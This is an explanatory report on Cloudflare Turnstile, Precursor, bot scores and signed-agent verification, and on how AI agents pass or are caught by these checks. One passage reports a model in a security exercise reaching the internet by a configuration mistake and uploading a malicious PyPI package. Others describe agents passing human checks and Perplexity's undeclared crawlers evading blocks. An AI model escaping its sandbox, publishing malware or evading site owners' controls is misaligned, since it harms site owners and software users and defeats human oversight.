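# Cloudflare Turnstile and telling humans from AI agents online

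## What Turnstile checks and how a visit is verified

Cloudflare Turnstile is a service that website owners add to sign-up forms, login pages and checkouts to keep out unwanted automated programs. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic for other organisations' sites, offers it as a replacement for the CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Turnstile examines the visitor's browser, usually without setting a puzzle, and gives the website a token, a short-lived proof of the completed check. The site's server must then verify the token with Cloudflare.

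A bot is any program that sends requests to websites automatically, whether or not the site's owner wants them. Google's search crawler is a bot, and so is a program that tries out stolen passwords on a login page. An AI agent is software in which an AI model decides each step of a task. The agents covered here operate a web browser for a user, opening pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. This makes them bots by definition, even when the user is a paying customer.

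### Why Cloudflare dropped the picture puzzle

CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart, and Cloudflare TV's *Privacy Preserving Alternative to ReCAPTCHA. AKA Turnstile* dates its invention to 2000. Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026) describes the premise as economic. A program may be able to pass the test, as long as doing so costs enough to make opening accounts or copying pages by the thousand unprofitable.

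Cloudflare launched Turnstile as an open beta in September 2022. In *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*, Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues wrote that everyone hates CAPTCHAs and that their inventor had come to regret the millions of hours people spend on them. They also criticized Google, whose free service, reCAPTCHA, they said had 98% of the market. They cited security researchers who had found that Google gives a better score to a browser that already holds a Google cookie. Google says it does not use this information to target advertising. Cloudflare was competing with Google, but it was already using its own browser checks, which had cut its use of CAPTCHAs by 91%. Turnstile made those checks free for any website, including sites that send no traffic through Cloudflare's network.

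Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, found a CAPTCHA service on 22.5% of the sites it examined for its 2026 figures. Google's reCAPTCHA accounted for 49.4% of those deployments and Turnstile for 39.4%. Cloudflare's earlier figure for Google was 98%, but the two companies probably did not count the same things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how far Google's share has fallen.

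### One sign-up form from start to finish

Suppose a shop wants to protect its sign-up form. The owner creates a Turnstile widget in Cloudflare's dashboard and receives a public sitekey, which goes into the page's code, and a secret key, which stays on the shop's server. When a visitor opens the page, their browser fetches Turnstile's script from Cloudflare and begins a challenge. Cloudflare uses this term for a check that it runs in the browser before allowing a page or an action.

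The challenge starts with several small JavaScript tests. Cloudflare's documentation names three kinds and groups the rest as tests for browser quirks and human behaviour. Proof-of-work requires the browser to complete a calculation before it can answer. A single visitor doesn't notice the extra work, but an operator who opens ten thousand accounts has to repeat it ten thousand times. Proof-of-space applies the same idea to memory or storage. Like older CAPTCHAs, both tests discourage bulk abuse by requiring work for each attempt, but the computer does that work regardless of who is using it.

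The third kind, probing web APIs, is closer to detection. Web APIs are the functions a browser offers to every page, such as those for drawing graphics or reading the screen size. A program looks suspicious if it identifies itself as desktop Chrome but its graphics functions respond as they would on a server with no monitor.

The results then determine the difficulty of what follows. Tatoris and colleagues described machine-learning models that compare a visitor with earlier visitors who passed, and computational puzzles whose difficulty varies by visitor. On recent Apple devices, Turnstile can also use Private Access Tokens, which let Apple vouch for the hardware and build on a protocol named Privacy Pass. What the visitor sees depends on the mode the shop has chosen. In managed mode, which Cloudflare recommends, visitors who look riskier get a checkbox to tick, but never images or distorted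 text. Non-interactive mode shows a loading spinner and requires no action, and invisible mode shows nothing. All three modes use the same challenge logic, according to Cloudflare's *Turnstile*.

When the challenge ends, the script writes the token, a string of up to 2,048 characters, into a hidden field of the form. Submitting the form sends the token to the shop's server with the email address and password. The server then sends the token and the shop's secret key to Siteverify, Cloudflare's verification service. Siteverify returns success or failure rather than a score, along with the time of the challenge, the hostname of the page where it ran and a label for the action, such as "login". The shop should still check that the hostname and label are the ones it expects, because otherwise the login page might accept a token from the newsletter form.

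Cloudflare's *Token validation* explains that a bot may complete the challenge and still fail at this point because Cloudflare has marked its token invalid based on bot-like signals. The widget's "Success!" message doesn't show that the visit passed, so the site's server has to check the token with Cloudflare.

According to Cloudflare's *Validate the token*, a token lasts 300 seconds and can be verified only once. A visitor who completes the check and then spends ten minutes choosing a password needs a new token. Cloudflare acknowledges that the single-use rule can fail because the record of a token's use takes time to spread across its global network. It aims to reject at least 99% of repeats that arrive five seconds or more after the first success, but two requests that present the same token almost at once may both succeed. This hardly matters for a newsletter, but a shop that gives each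 new account a voucher would want an additional safeguard of its own.

### What fails when the server never asks

Everything before the call to Siteverify happens on a machine that the visitor controls. A bot can skip the sign-up page and send a name and an email address straight to the shop's server, with any string in the token field. If the server doesn't check the token with Cloudflare, it will accept them. Cloudflare states in its documentation that without the Siteverify call, "your website or application is not protected." Human visitors still see a working widget, so the owner may not notice that the call is missing.

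Enough sites skip the server's half of the check that Cloudflare built a product to fix the mistake. In *Agents can now set up your website's security with Turnstile Spin* (25 September 2026), the company described these sites as exposed to bots and offered to have an AI coding agent complete the setup. Cloudflare's *Turnstile Spin* gives the procedure. A banner appears in the dashboard when a widget has no matching Siteverify traffic. The owner copies a prompt from it into a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor. The agent searches the site's code for the form and the program that handles it, proposes where to make changes, and asks for confirmation before adding the missing call. It then tests the result with a fresh token and confirms that the server rejects that token when it is used again.

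In the sample code that comes with Spin, the server rejects the form if Siteverify does not answer within ten seconds. This is the safer choice against bots, but an outage at Cloudflare would stop every sign-up at the shop.

### The widget, the challenge page and the bot score

People easily confuse two other Cloudflare checks with the Turnstile widget. The widget sits inside a page the visitor has already reached and holds back one action, such as submitting a form.

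A challenge page comes earlier than the widget, interrupting the request and filling the whole screen until the check is over. Site owners set rules for when it appears, for instance when one address is fetching the entire catalogue. A visitor who passes gets a cookie named cf_clearance instead of a token, and the cookie lets them skip further challenges for a while. The default is 30 minutes, according to ObservePoint's *What is the cf_clearance cookie?*, but site owners can change it. Cloudflare's *Clearance* describes three levels of the cookie. A visitor who has passed an interactive challenge skips all the others, while one who has passed only a non-interactive challenge must still face the harder kinds. Cloudflare ties the cookie to the device it was issued to and advises sites to limit how many requests one cookie can make. Sites can also have the Turnstile widget issue this cookie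 along with the token.

The bot score is Cloudflare's estimate, from 1 to 99, of how likely a request is to be automated, with lower scores meaning automation is more likely. It involves no challenge. In its *Glossary*, Cloudflare classes 1 to 29 as likely automated and 30 to 99 as likely human. Cloudflare gives a score of 1 to requests that match known malicious fingerprints with high confidence, and a machine-learning engine produces most of the scores from 2 to 99. Only customers on an Enterprise plan with Bot Management see the score for every request, and they write their own rules for using it. The score doesn't measure a request's purpose, so a harmless price-comparison tool and a password-stealing bot can both score 5.

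### What a pass shows

A Turnstile pass shows that the browser and its environment looked acceptable to Cloudflare at the moment of the check. It cannot establish that the visitor is human, because most visitors pass without doing anything, and software can click the checkbox when one appears. Cloudflare nevertheless writes in *Clearance* that the cf_clearance cookie proves its holder is "a verified human". In *Introducing Precursor* (July 2026), Elmore and Wolters acknowledged for Cloudflare that bots can run JavaScript, use real browsers and pass individual CAPTCHAs without raising suspicion. They gave this as the reason for Precursor, a newer product that judges behaviour over a whole session.

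A pass also doesn't show good intentions. A person hired to open fake accounts by hand uses a real browser and gets the same token as a customer. An AI agent ordering groceries for its user may look exactly like one hoarding concert tickets. Turnstile does stop crude automation and make other automation more expensive, which is useful on a sign-up form. But this is less than the widget's wording, "Verify you are human", suggests.

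### How often it runs, and how much traffic is automated

Elmore and Wolters say Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day. In *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore gave a higher figure of 7.67 billion a day in February 2026, but they counted the widget and the full-page challenges together. Their figures for security checks rise from 2.14 billion a day in 2023 to 3 billion in 2024 and 5.35 billion in 2025. These figures all count checks rather than people. Someone who logs in to three sites can set off three checks, and a bot that retries all night can set off thousands.

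The best-known figure for automated traffic also comes from Cloudflare. On 3 June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that automated systems now made 57.5% of HTTP requests to web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Three months earlier, he had expected automated requests to overtake human ones in 2027. An HTTP request is a single fetch from a server, so the figure counts requests, not visitors. In Tech Times' example, a person shopping for a camera might open five tabs, while an agent doing the same could fetch thousands of pages.

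Prince blamed AI agents for the surge, but the 57.5% covers all automated requests, including those from crawlers that sites welcome. It therefore doesn't measure how much traffic comes from agents or how much is abusive. The figure also depends on how Cloudflare sorts requests into human and automated, which Prince called "a bit messy", and it covers only the traffic Cloudflare can see, which Elmore and Wolters put at more than 20% of the web.

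### Privacy claims and blocked browsers

In 2022, Cloudflare promoted Turnstile partly on privacy. Tatoris and colleagues wrote that Turnstile never looks for cookies, such as a login cookie, or uses them to collect or store information. In its current documentation, Cloudflare adds that Turnstile processes only the data strictly necessary for security and does not read what visitors type into forms.

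These are Cloudflare's descriptions of its own code, and they allow for a fair amount of data collection. The security vendor Penligent, summarising Cloudflare's privacy addendum, lists the visitor's IP address, the browser's name for itself, the site concerned and the TLS fingerprint, which is the distinctive way a program opens an encrypted connection. Enterprise customers can also receive an "ephemeral ID" with each verification, which Cloudflare documents as a device fingerprint ID. The promise about cookies must be qualified too, because a site can now choose to have the widget set the clearance cookie.

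The sharpest complaints concern the browser fingerprint, the set of browser and device properties that a website can read, such as fonts, screen size and graphics hardware. In hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026), the site's owner reported in May that Turnstile had begun to loop endlessly in a browser built on WebKitGTK, a Linux version of the engine behind Safari. Turnstile's test page reported that the browser was disguising its graphics hardware, and Cloudflare explained in an accompanying message that privacy tools which block or randomise fingerprinting make a browser look like a bot. This shows that Turnstile reads the graphics details and treats masking as suspicious, which a bot detector would also do, so it doesn't support the owner's conclusion that tracking was the only possible motive. Whatever the motive, someone who hides their graphics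 card for privacy can look more suspicious to Turnstile than a program driving an unmodified copy of Chrome.

Masking does not always lead to failure. One participant in a Privacy Guides forum thread about the post, *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, reported passing every Cloudflare check in Mullvad Browser with all its fingerprinting protections on. Users of Pale Moon, a small independent browser, had described similar loops in April. In that discussion, *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, Kand_in_Sky (2026) suggested a technical cause but took it from the chatbot Grok, so there is better evidence for the loops than for the explanation.

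These individual reports can't be used to estimate how many people Turnstile turns away. Cloudflare accepts that the problem exists, and lists among the limits of its challenges that they cannot support browser extensions that alter the browser's stated identity or its graphics functions. Bacevicius and colleagues read complaints on social media and in support tickets before they redesigned the widget, and found much of the frustration avoidable. They tested the new design on eight people in eight countries. They shortened error messages and replaced "Send Feedback" with "Troubleshoot", which helps a visitor whose clock is wrong but does little for one whose browser Turnstile flags as suspicious. On 17 November 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Turnstile verification failures* (2026) that it was investigating failures among users with fingerprinting protection switched on, including users of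 the browser Helium.

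## How AI agents pass the check and how behaviour can reveal them

In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, getting past Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" checkbox. The user had asked the agent to convert a video. It ticked the box along the way, noting in its running commentary that the click was necessary to prove it was not a bot.

Cloudflare had set no puzzle, so the agent's skill with images had little to do with passing the check. AI models can now solve many visual puzzles, which undermines older CAPTCHAs. Agents also use genuine browsers, which matters more for Turnstile because it mainly inspects the browser.

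### Puzzles that models solve, and one that held an agent up

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* gives success rates for three models from 2025 on the picture grids of Google's reCAPTCHA v2. On a fixed grid of nine images, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56.3% of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% and GPT-5 solved 22.7%. When the grid replaced each clicked image with a new one, the best rate was 21.2%. When an object could span several squares, no model reached 2%. Roundtable blamed GPT-5's poor performance largely on excessive reasoning.

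Those models are now old. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, Neal Agarwal's browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Some of Schneier's human readers did worse, including one who was stuck on level 4, unable to work out which squares the game counted as vegetables.

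Schneier contrasted this with a case from the same month. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet through a configuration mistake. The model tried to open an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which required solving a CAPTCHA. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the CAPTCHA stumped the model. According to the account Schneier quoted, the puzzle asked for the shape that didn't match the others. Mythos 5 went over the same images repeatedly without settling on an answer, until the challenge expired and it had to start again.

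The CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5, but the model eventually registered with PyPI and uploaded a malicious package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic's timeline suggests that the model spent more effort on other requirements. From roughly action 85 to action 560, out of 1,881, it looked for an email address that PyPI would accept and for a phone number it could use to get one.

Mythos 5 and GPT-5 both seem to have lost time deliberating, a weakness faster models may not have. A site owner can't rely on a puzzle that one leading model solves and another fails, especially when some customers fail it too.

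### Why a genuine browser gets through

Turnstile's tests of web APIs are good at exposing programs that pretend to be ordinary browsers, but an agent working inside its user's own copy of Chrome is using a real one. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded what a website could read from seven AI agents. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use produced identical browser fingerprints, because the website was reading properties of the laptop, such as its screen size and processor.

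Agents that run on a company's servers were easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent reported a single installed font, Calibri, and 13 processor cores, whether it identified its system as Linux or as a Mac. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, reported no fonts. A detector could use these oddities to recognise the agents, but only until the operator changed its servers.

Companies that sell rival detectors have run most of the direct comparisons. In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, Roundtable compared its own product, Proof of Human, with Turnstile and three other systems. It ran 150 automated sessions against each, on tasks such as filling in a sign-up form or writing a product review. Simple scripts, tools that take over a person's real browser, and AI agents each accounted for a third of the sessions.

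Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's own product highest and Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro lowest. A system that caught every simple script and nothing else would have scored 33%.

According to Roundtable, the two lowest scorers did worse because they rely mainly on the device and the network, while the others also examine behaviour. Cloudflare lists human behaviour among the things Turnstile tests, but a visitor who ticks one box leaves little behaviour to examine. The larger problem with the benchmark is that Roundtable did not test any people, so a detector that flagged every visitor as a bot would have scored 100%.

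A more dramatic result from November 2026 has the same gap. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reported that in a test by Resemble AI, six existing tools each caught at most 14.8% of the agents, while Resemble's own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo pointed out that neither figure came with a sample size or the rate at which humans were mistaken for agents.

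In *Broken Gates*, university researchers Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) gave each of several AI agents 20 attempts at Turnstile. Some agents passed and others failed. This suggests that Turnstile still stops some agents, but a site owner can't count on it to stop a capable one in an ordinary browser.

### How Precursor watches a whole visit

Cloudflare's answer is Precursor, which keeps collecting evidence while the visitor uses the site. Elmore and Wolters argue that a bot can look legitimate for a short time but has trouble behaving like a person for a whole visit.

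Suppose the shop from the earlier example turns Precursor on. Cloudflare inserts a small script into the shop's pages as they pass through its network, so the shop doesn't have to change its own code. Precursor, unlike Turnstile, therefore needs the site's traffic to go through Cloudflare. In the visitor's browser, the script listens for pointer movements, keyboard activity, and changes in which part of the page is active or whether the tab is visible. It holds these events in memory briefly and sends them to Cloudflare at regular intervals.

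Cloudflare's servers then check the streams against one another. For example, typing should occur only when a text field is active, and pointer movement should fit the time the page was visible. Other checks concern the movement itself. A person's hand pivots at the wrist, so the pointer often travels in an arc, with a slight tremor and small corrections near the target. A person also takes a moment to click a checkbox after seeing it. Elmore and Wolters contrast this with an automation library that moved the pointer in straight lines at a constant speed and kept returning to the same starting point.

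The results accumulate in a record for the whole session, which a bot can't clear by refreshing the page. The mode the shop has chosen determines how the signals are used. Cloudflare's *Precursor* explains that Monitor mode collects signals without acting on them. In Armed mode, the signals can change the visitor's bot score and weaken or cancel the clearance cookie from an earlier challenge. A visitor who passed a challenge on arrival may therefore face another at the checkout.

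The shop can also require visitors without a verified session to pass a short challenge before they enter. Cloudflare warns that this may affect programs that aren't browsers, such as the servers behind a mobile app or scheduled jobs that exchange data with the site. The shop may depend on these bots, and it has to write exceptions for them.

Precursor is part of Cloudflare's Enterprise Bot Management. Cloudflare began rolling it out free of charge in July, ahead of a general release planned for later in 2026. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, reports that by August Precursor was producing 206 million evaluation events in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly, the domains customers manage through Cloudflare), or about 2,800 per zone. These figures show wide use, but they don't measure how many visitors there were or how many bots were caught, and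 Lee and Elmore give no error rate.

Lee and Elmore report two patterns. Suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a session, after a check at the entrance would have finished. Sessions also switch from human to agent and back, as when a customer browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an AI assistant. A sudden change from human to mechanical movement may therefore be an attack or a legitimate purchase, and Lee and Elmore accept that site owners need to know the purpose before they block it.

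### Testing whether behaviour gives agents away

The FP-Agent study is the best public test of the idea behind Precursor, although it did not test Precursor itself. Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times in all. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who supplied 546 runs from their own computers. A script recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features.

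None of the agents moved the pointer across the page. It appeared at the target at the moment of the click, whereas the students' pointers left continuous trails. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas Agent and Perplexity's Comet pasted text into fields instead of typing it. Browser Use, Manus and the open-source Skyvern pressed keys, but on average they left less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and with much more variation.

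Scrolling was a less reliable way to tell agents from students. Agents moved down the page in jumps, and most scrolled for shorter times and distances than the students did. ChatGPT Agent's scrolls, however, were longer than the students' on average.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to decide whether each run came from a person or from one of the seven agents. They trained it on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of runs given a label that were labelled correctly with the share of runs that should have had that label and received it. A perfect score is 1. In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

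| Features used | All tasks in training | New task: flights | New task: shopping | New task: forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The behaviour-based classifier was almost perfect on familiar tasks but much weaker on a new one, which matters for a product that has to work on thousands of different websites. Confusing one agent with another also lowers the score, so the drop does not directly measure how often the classifier mistook people for agents. Agents' lack of pointer movement may still distinguish them from people on a page where the finer differences between agents disappear.

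The high scores from combining both kinds of feature also call for some caution. The agents that ran locally used a handful of the researchers' machines, while the students brought their own, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share fingerprints in practice, even though they shared none in the study's data.

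Detection also took time. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute of activity with both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. A login may take only ten seconds, so this supports Cloudflare's decision to watch the session instead of adding more behaviour tests to the widget. But a bot that needs only one quick action may still finish before there is enough evidence to detect it.

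The researchers also switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent the seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus was already in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, since the researchers trained their classifier on these same seven agents. They did not test Turnstile, Precursor or the paid version of Bot Management. The result shows that a site owner who turns on the "Block AI Bots" setting may still admit most AI agents.

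Wang and colleagues tested all seven agents as shipped and found no sign that they were trying to avoid detection. The researchers expect the gap to narrow if developers make agents act more like people. Criminals have an obvious reason to do that, and the maker of a shopping assistant may have one too if websites keep turning its customers away.

### Privacy, and a detector that keeps changing

Precursor raises a stronger privacy objection than the Turnstile widget. Visitors encounter the widget at a login or a checkout, but Precursor can record pointer movements and typing rhythm across an entire site. Typing rhythm can also help identify a person. Wang and colleagues took their measures of typing rhythm from research on keystroke biometrics, which uses the way people type to tell them apart.

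Elmore and Wolters say that the script records when a visitor presses keys, but not which keys. They add that Cloudflare evaluates the data as aggregate patterns, keeps it out of customers' dashboards, and does not tie it to user accounts, login identities or lasting profiles. These are meaningful limits on use, but Cloudflare still collects the data. Outsiders would struggle to check these claims from the code, because Cloudflare deliberately obscures the script and builds a new version for each response.

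Precursor's data also feeds Adaptive Intelligence, which Cloudflare launched on 31 August 2026. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope describes it as a response to attackers who change their methods in days, while detection models go months between versions. One part is already running and continuously retrains the machine-learning model behind the bot score. Of two further parts still to come, one will create short-lived rules against particular attacks, and the other will learn from customers' reports of wrongly scored visitors. Pope accepts that determined attackers will always get through, and says the aim is to make each success too expensive to be worth repeating.

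Cloudflare runs a new version silently alongside the old one before switching to it, and compares measures such as how often visitors solve their challenges. This should catch a version that starts flagging ordinary customers. But agents can pass challenges too, so a high pass rate among flagged visitors doesn't prove they were people.

### What a small error rate would mean

Pope writes that customers can tolerate an occasional bot, and that wrongly turning away a real visitor is the failure that harms them. The published tests provide very little evidence of how often this happens. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would be about 109 human runs. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on those runs, its true error rate could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence.

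At Cloudflare's scale, even a far smaller error rate would affect many people. Suppose that half of Turnstile's nearly 3 billion daily checks involve people and that it wrongly fails one in a thousand of them. Both figures are assumptions, because neither is known. Turnstile would then wrongly fail about 1.5 million checks a day. If each person affected failed three checks, that would be 500,000 people a day. At an error rate of 1%, it would be 5 million.

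Some of them would get through on a second attempt, and in Precursor's case a wrong judgement may lead only to another challenge. But the errors would probably affect some people more than others. Someone who navigates by keyboard alone produces no pointer movements, and a password manager fills in a login form without any typing. A detector trained mostly on people who use a mouse and type their own passwords could misjudge the same visitors repeatedly.

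## How Cloudflare identifies and admits declared agents

An operator that wants websites to admit its agent can avoid these judgements about behaviour by declaring the agent. This only helps if a site can check the declaration, and the two traditional clues are weak.

A web request normally includes a User-Agent header, a line of text naming the program that sent it. The sender can write anything there, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot. Meunier and Major (2026) write in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent driving Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may also have to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, which makes the header a poor place for the agent's own name.

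IP addresses are harder to fake, but they show where a request came from on the network, not who sent it. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, and the cloud company owns the addresses. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major call this expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use.

### Signing a request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, uses a digital signature instead. The operator keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

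Suppose a company runs a shopping agent from the domain agent.example. Following the steps in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, it generates the two keys and puts the public one in a file at a fixed location on its website. It signs that file as well, so that nobody can copy it to another site and register in the company's name. It then registers the file's location with Cloudflare, and once Cloudflare approves the agent, the company's software signs each request. A simplified request looks like this:

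```
GET /camera HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "agent.example"
Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=12:00:00; expires=12:01:00;
    keyid="k7Qx"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: mB4f9Lz
```

The first two lines request the shop's camera page. Signature-Agent gives the site where the company publishes its key. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the shop's domain (the "authority") and the Signature-Agent line. It also gives the signing and expiry times, an identifier for the key and a tag stating the signature's purpose. The last line is the signature itself.

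Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes how Cloudflare checks a signed request. Cloudflare looks for the three signature headers, confirms that it knows the key, and checks the expiry time and the tag. It then reconstructs the signed text from the request and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If any check fails, Cloudflare falls back on its other ways of identifying bots.

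The expiry time limits replay, in which someone captures a signed request and reuses its signature. In the example, the signature covers the shop's domain but not the page, so for one minute a thief could attach it to any request to that shop, including an order. Operators can limit which requests a stolen signature works for by also signing the page and the type of request, but the draft standard doesn't require this. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare advises that a minute is often enough.

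Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, warned an internet standards mailing list in October 2025 that the mechanism "may be insufficient" for this use. Patton and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, but the current draft doesn't require this.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It requires a new format for the Signature-Agent line, but Cloudflare accepts only the old one, according to its integration guide. If the guide is up to date, an operator who follows the latest draft exactly will fail Cloudflare's check.

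### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a private key for agent.example signed the request. The shop can therefore recognise the same platform across visits and set rules for it. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature also doesn't identify the user. One customer of the platform may be buying a camera while another tests stolen card numbers, and both requests carry valid signatures. Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for AI agents, compared the signature to a passport and wrote that it would "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. But the signature proves only that the request came through Browserbase, so the shop still has to decide how far to trust Browserbase's vetting of its customers.

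When an agent platform relays a request, the server sees the intermediary but not the user, a problem Cloudflare calls transitive trust. Cloudflare is experimenting with an existing header, Forwarded, in which a platform can name the party behind a request. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) returned to the problem in November and proposed a collaborative approach.

The absence of a signature proves nothing. Most web requests have none, whether they come from people or from bots.

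### From verified bots to BotBase

Cloudflare kept a list of verified bots before it began checking signatures. Operators applied with their IP addresses or domain records, and staff reviewed the applications by hand. In July 2025, Cloudflare began accepting signatures and gave priority to applicants that used them. Its default settings let verified bots in.

That list suited crawlers that work for a single company. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category, signed agents, for agents that end users direct. The agent's platform had to sign its requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT Agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Cloudflare added its own Browser Rendering service. Cloudflare gives Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, so a shop that blocks all low scores would need an exception to let it in.

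According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, signed agents stopped being a separate category on 1 July 2026 and became verified bots. Cloudflare now labels a verified bot "direct" if only its operator can send requests with it and "intermediary" if many end users can. A search crawler is usually direct, and a remote browser service is an intermediary.

A verified bot must identify itself honestly and must not abuse its access. It can identify itself through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent, or reverse DNS (a lookup that links an IP address to a domain name). To avoid abusing its access, it must keep to reasonable request rates, must not evade site owners' preferences, and must obey robots.txt, the file where a site states which pages bots may fetch.

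An operator can therefore still qualify with IP addresses, even though their weaknesses helped prompt Web Bot Auth. So being on the list doesn't show that an agent signs its requests. Among the best-known consumer agents, ChatGPT Agent is the clearest example of one that does, and it was signing them by August 2025.

Cloudflare launched BotBase, its new directory of known bots, on the same day as the new definition. It records what each bot does, such as indexing pages for search, training models or completing purchases. Cloudflare is also adding information about what each bot keeps from the pages it reads. Unlike the previous directory, BotBase can include badly behaved bots, so an entry is not an endorsement. Enterprise Bot Management customers can search it in their dashboard, and Cloudflare publishes the tracked bots on its public Radar site. In *BotBase*, Cloudflare describes the directory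 as a tool for visibility. Site owners have to use their security rules or traffic settings to block a bot.

### What the site owner still decides

Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that verification now makes a bot "allowable" rather than admitting it by default. Whether it is admitted depends on which kinds of bot the site accepts. All customers, including those on the free plan, can choose separately for each of three kinds (Search, Agent and Training) whether to allow it, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements.

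Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block Agent and Training bots on pages with ads but still allow Search bots. They reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

This default can put honest agents at a disadvantage. On a new site that keeps it, a declared shopping agent can't open a product page that carries ads. An undeclared agent may get in, since the FP-Agent study found that agents that don't identify themselves can pass Cloudflare's free AI-bot controls. On these pages, the default works against Lee and Becker's aim of giving honest bots "more access, not less".

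In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced tools for charging agents for access, and in November its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) added controls for personal agents.

### Losing verified status, and treatment short of a block

A bot can lose its verified status if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, an attacker takes over its IP addresses, or its operator leaves security holes unpatched. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has also refused the status to bots that reproduce pages in full. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuing checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server sends error 429, "Too Many Requests".

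Lee and Elmore want alternatives to simply blocking unwanted bots. If a site always responds the same way, a bot's developer can experiment until something gets through. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem", and in August 2026 they described three responses due towards the end of the year.

One response is to block, challenge or admit suspected bots at random, which makes the defence harder to study. Another is AI Labyrinth, which gives a bot AI-generated material in place of the real site. The site's owner can choose an endless maze of linked pages, a summary that is useless for training a model, or deliberately false content such as invented prices. The third is to queue welcome bots instead of refusing them, as a shop could do with legitimate shopping agents at busy times.

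Serving false content makes a detection error more serious. A customer who faces an unnecessary challenge knows that something is wrong, but if Cloudflare mistook a customer's shopping assistant for a scraper, the assistant could report an invented price and the customer might never find out.

### The Perplexity dispute

In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions by looking up web pages, from its list of verified bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues explained in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, but Perplexity was still getting their content.

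To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed. It banned all bots in robots.txt, added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared bots, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity returned detailed information about their content. Corral and colleagues reported that after a declared bot was blocked, a program posing as Chrome on a Mac sent requests from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. They estimated 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare lifted the ban in robots.txt but showed it a block page.

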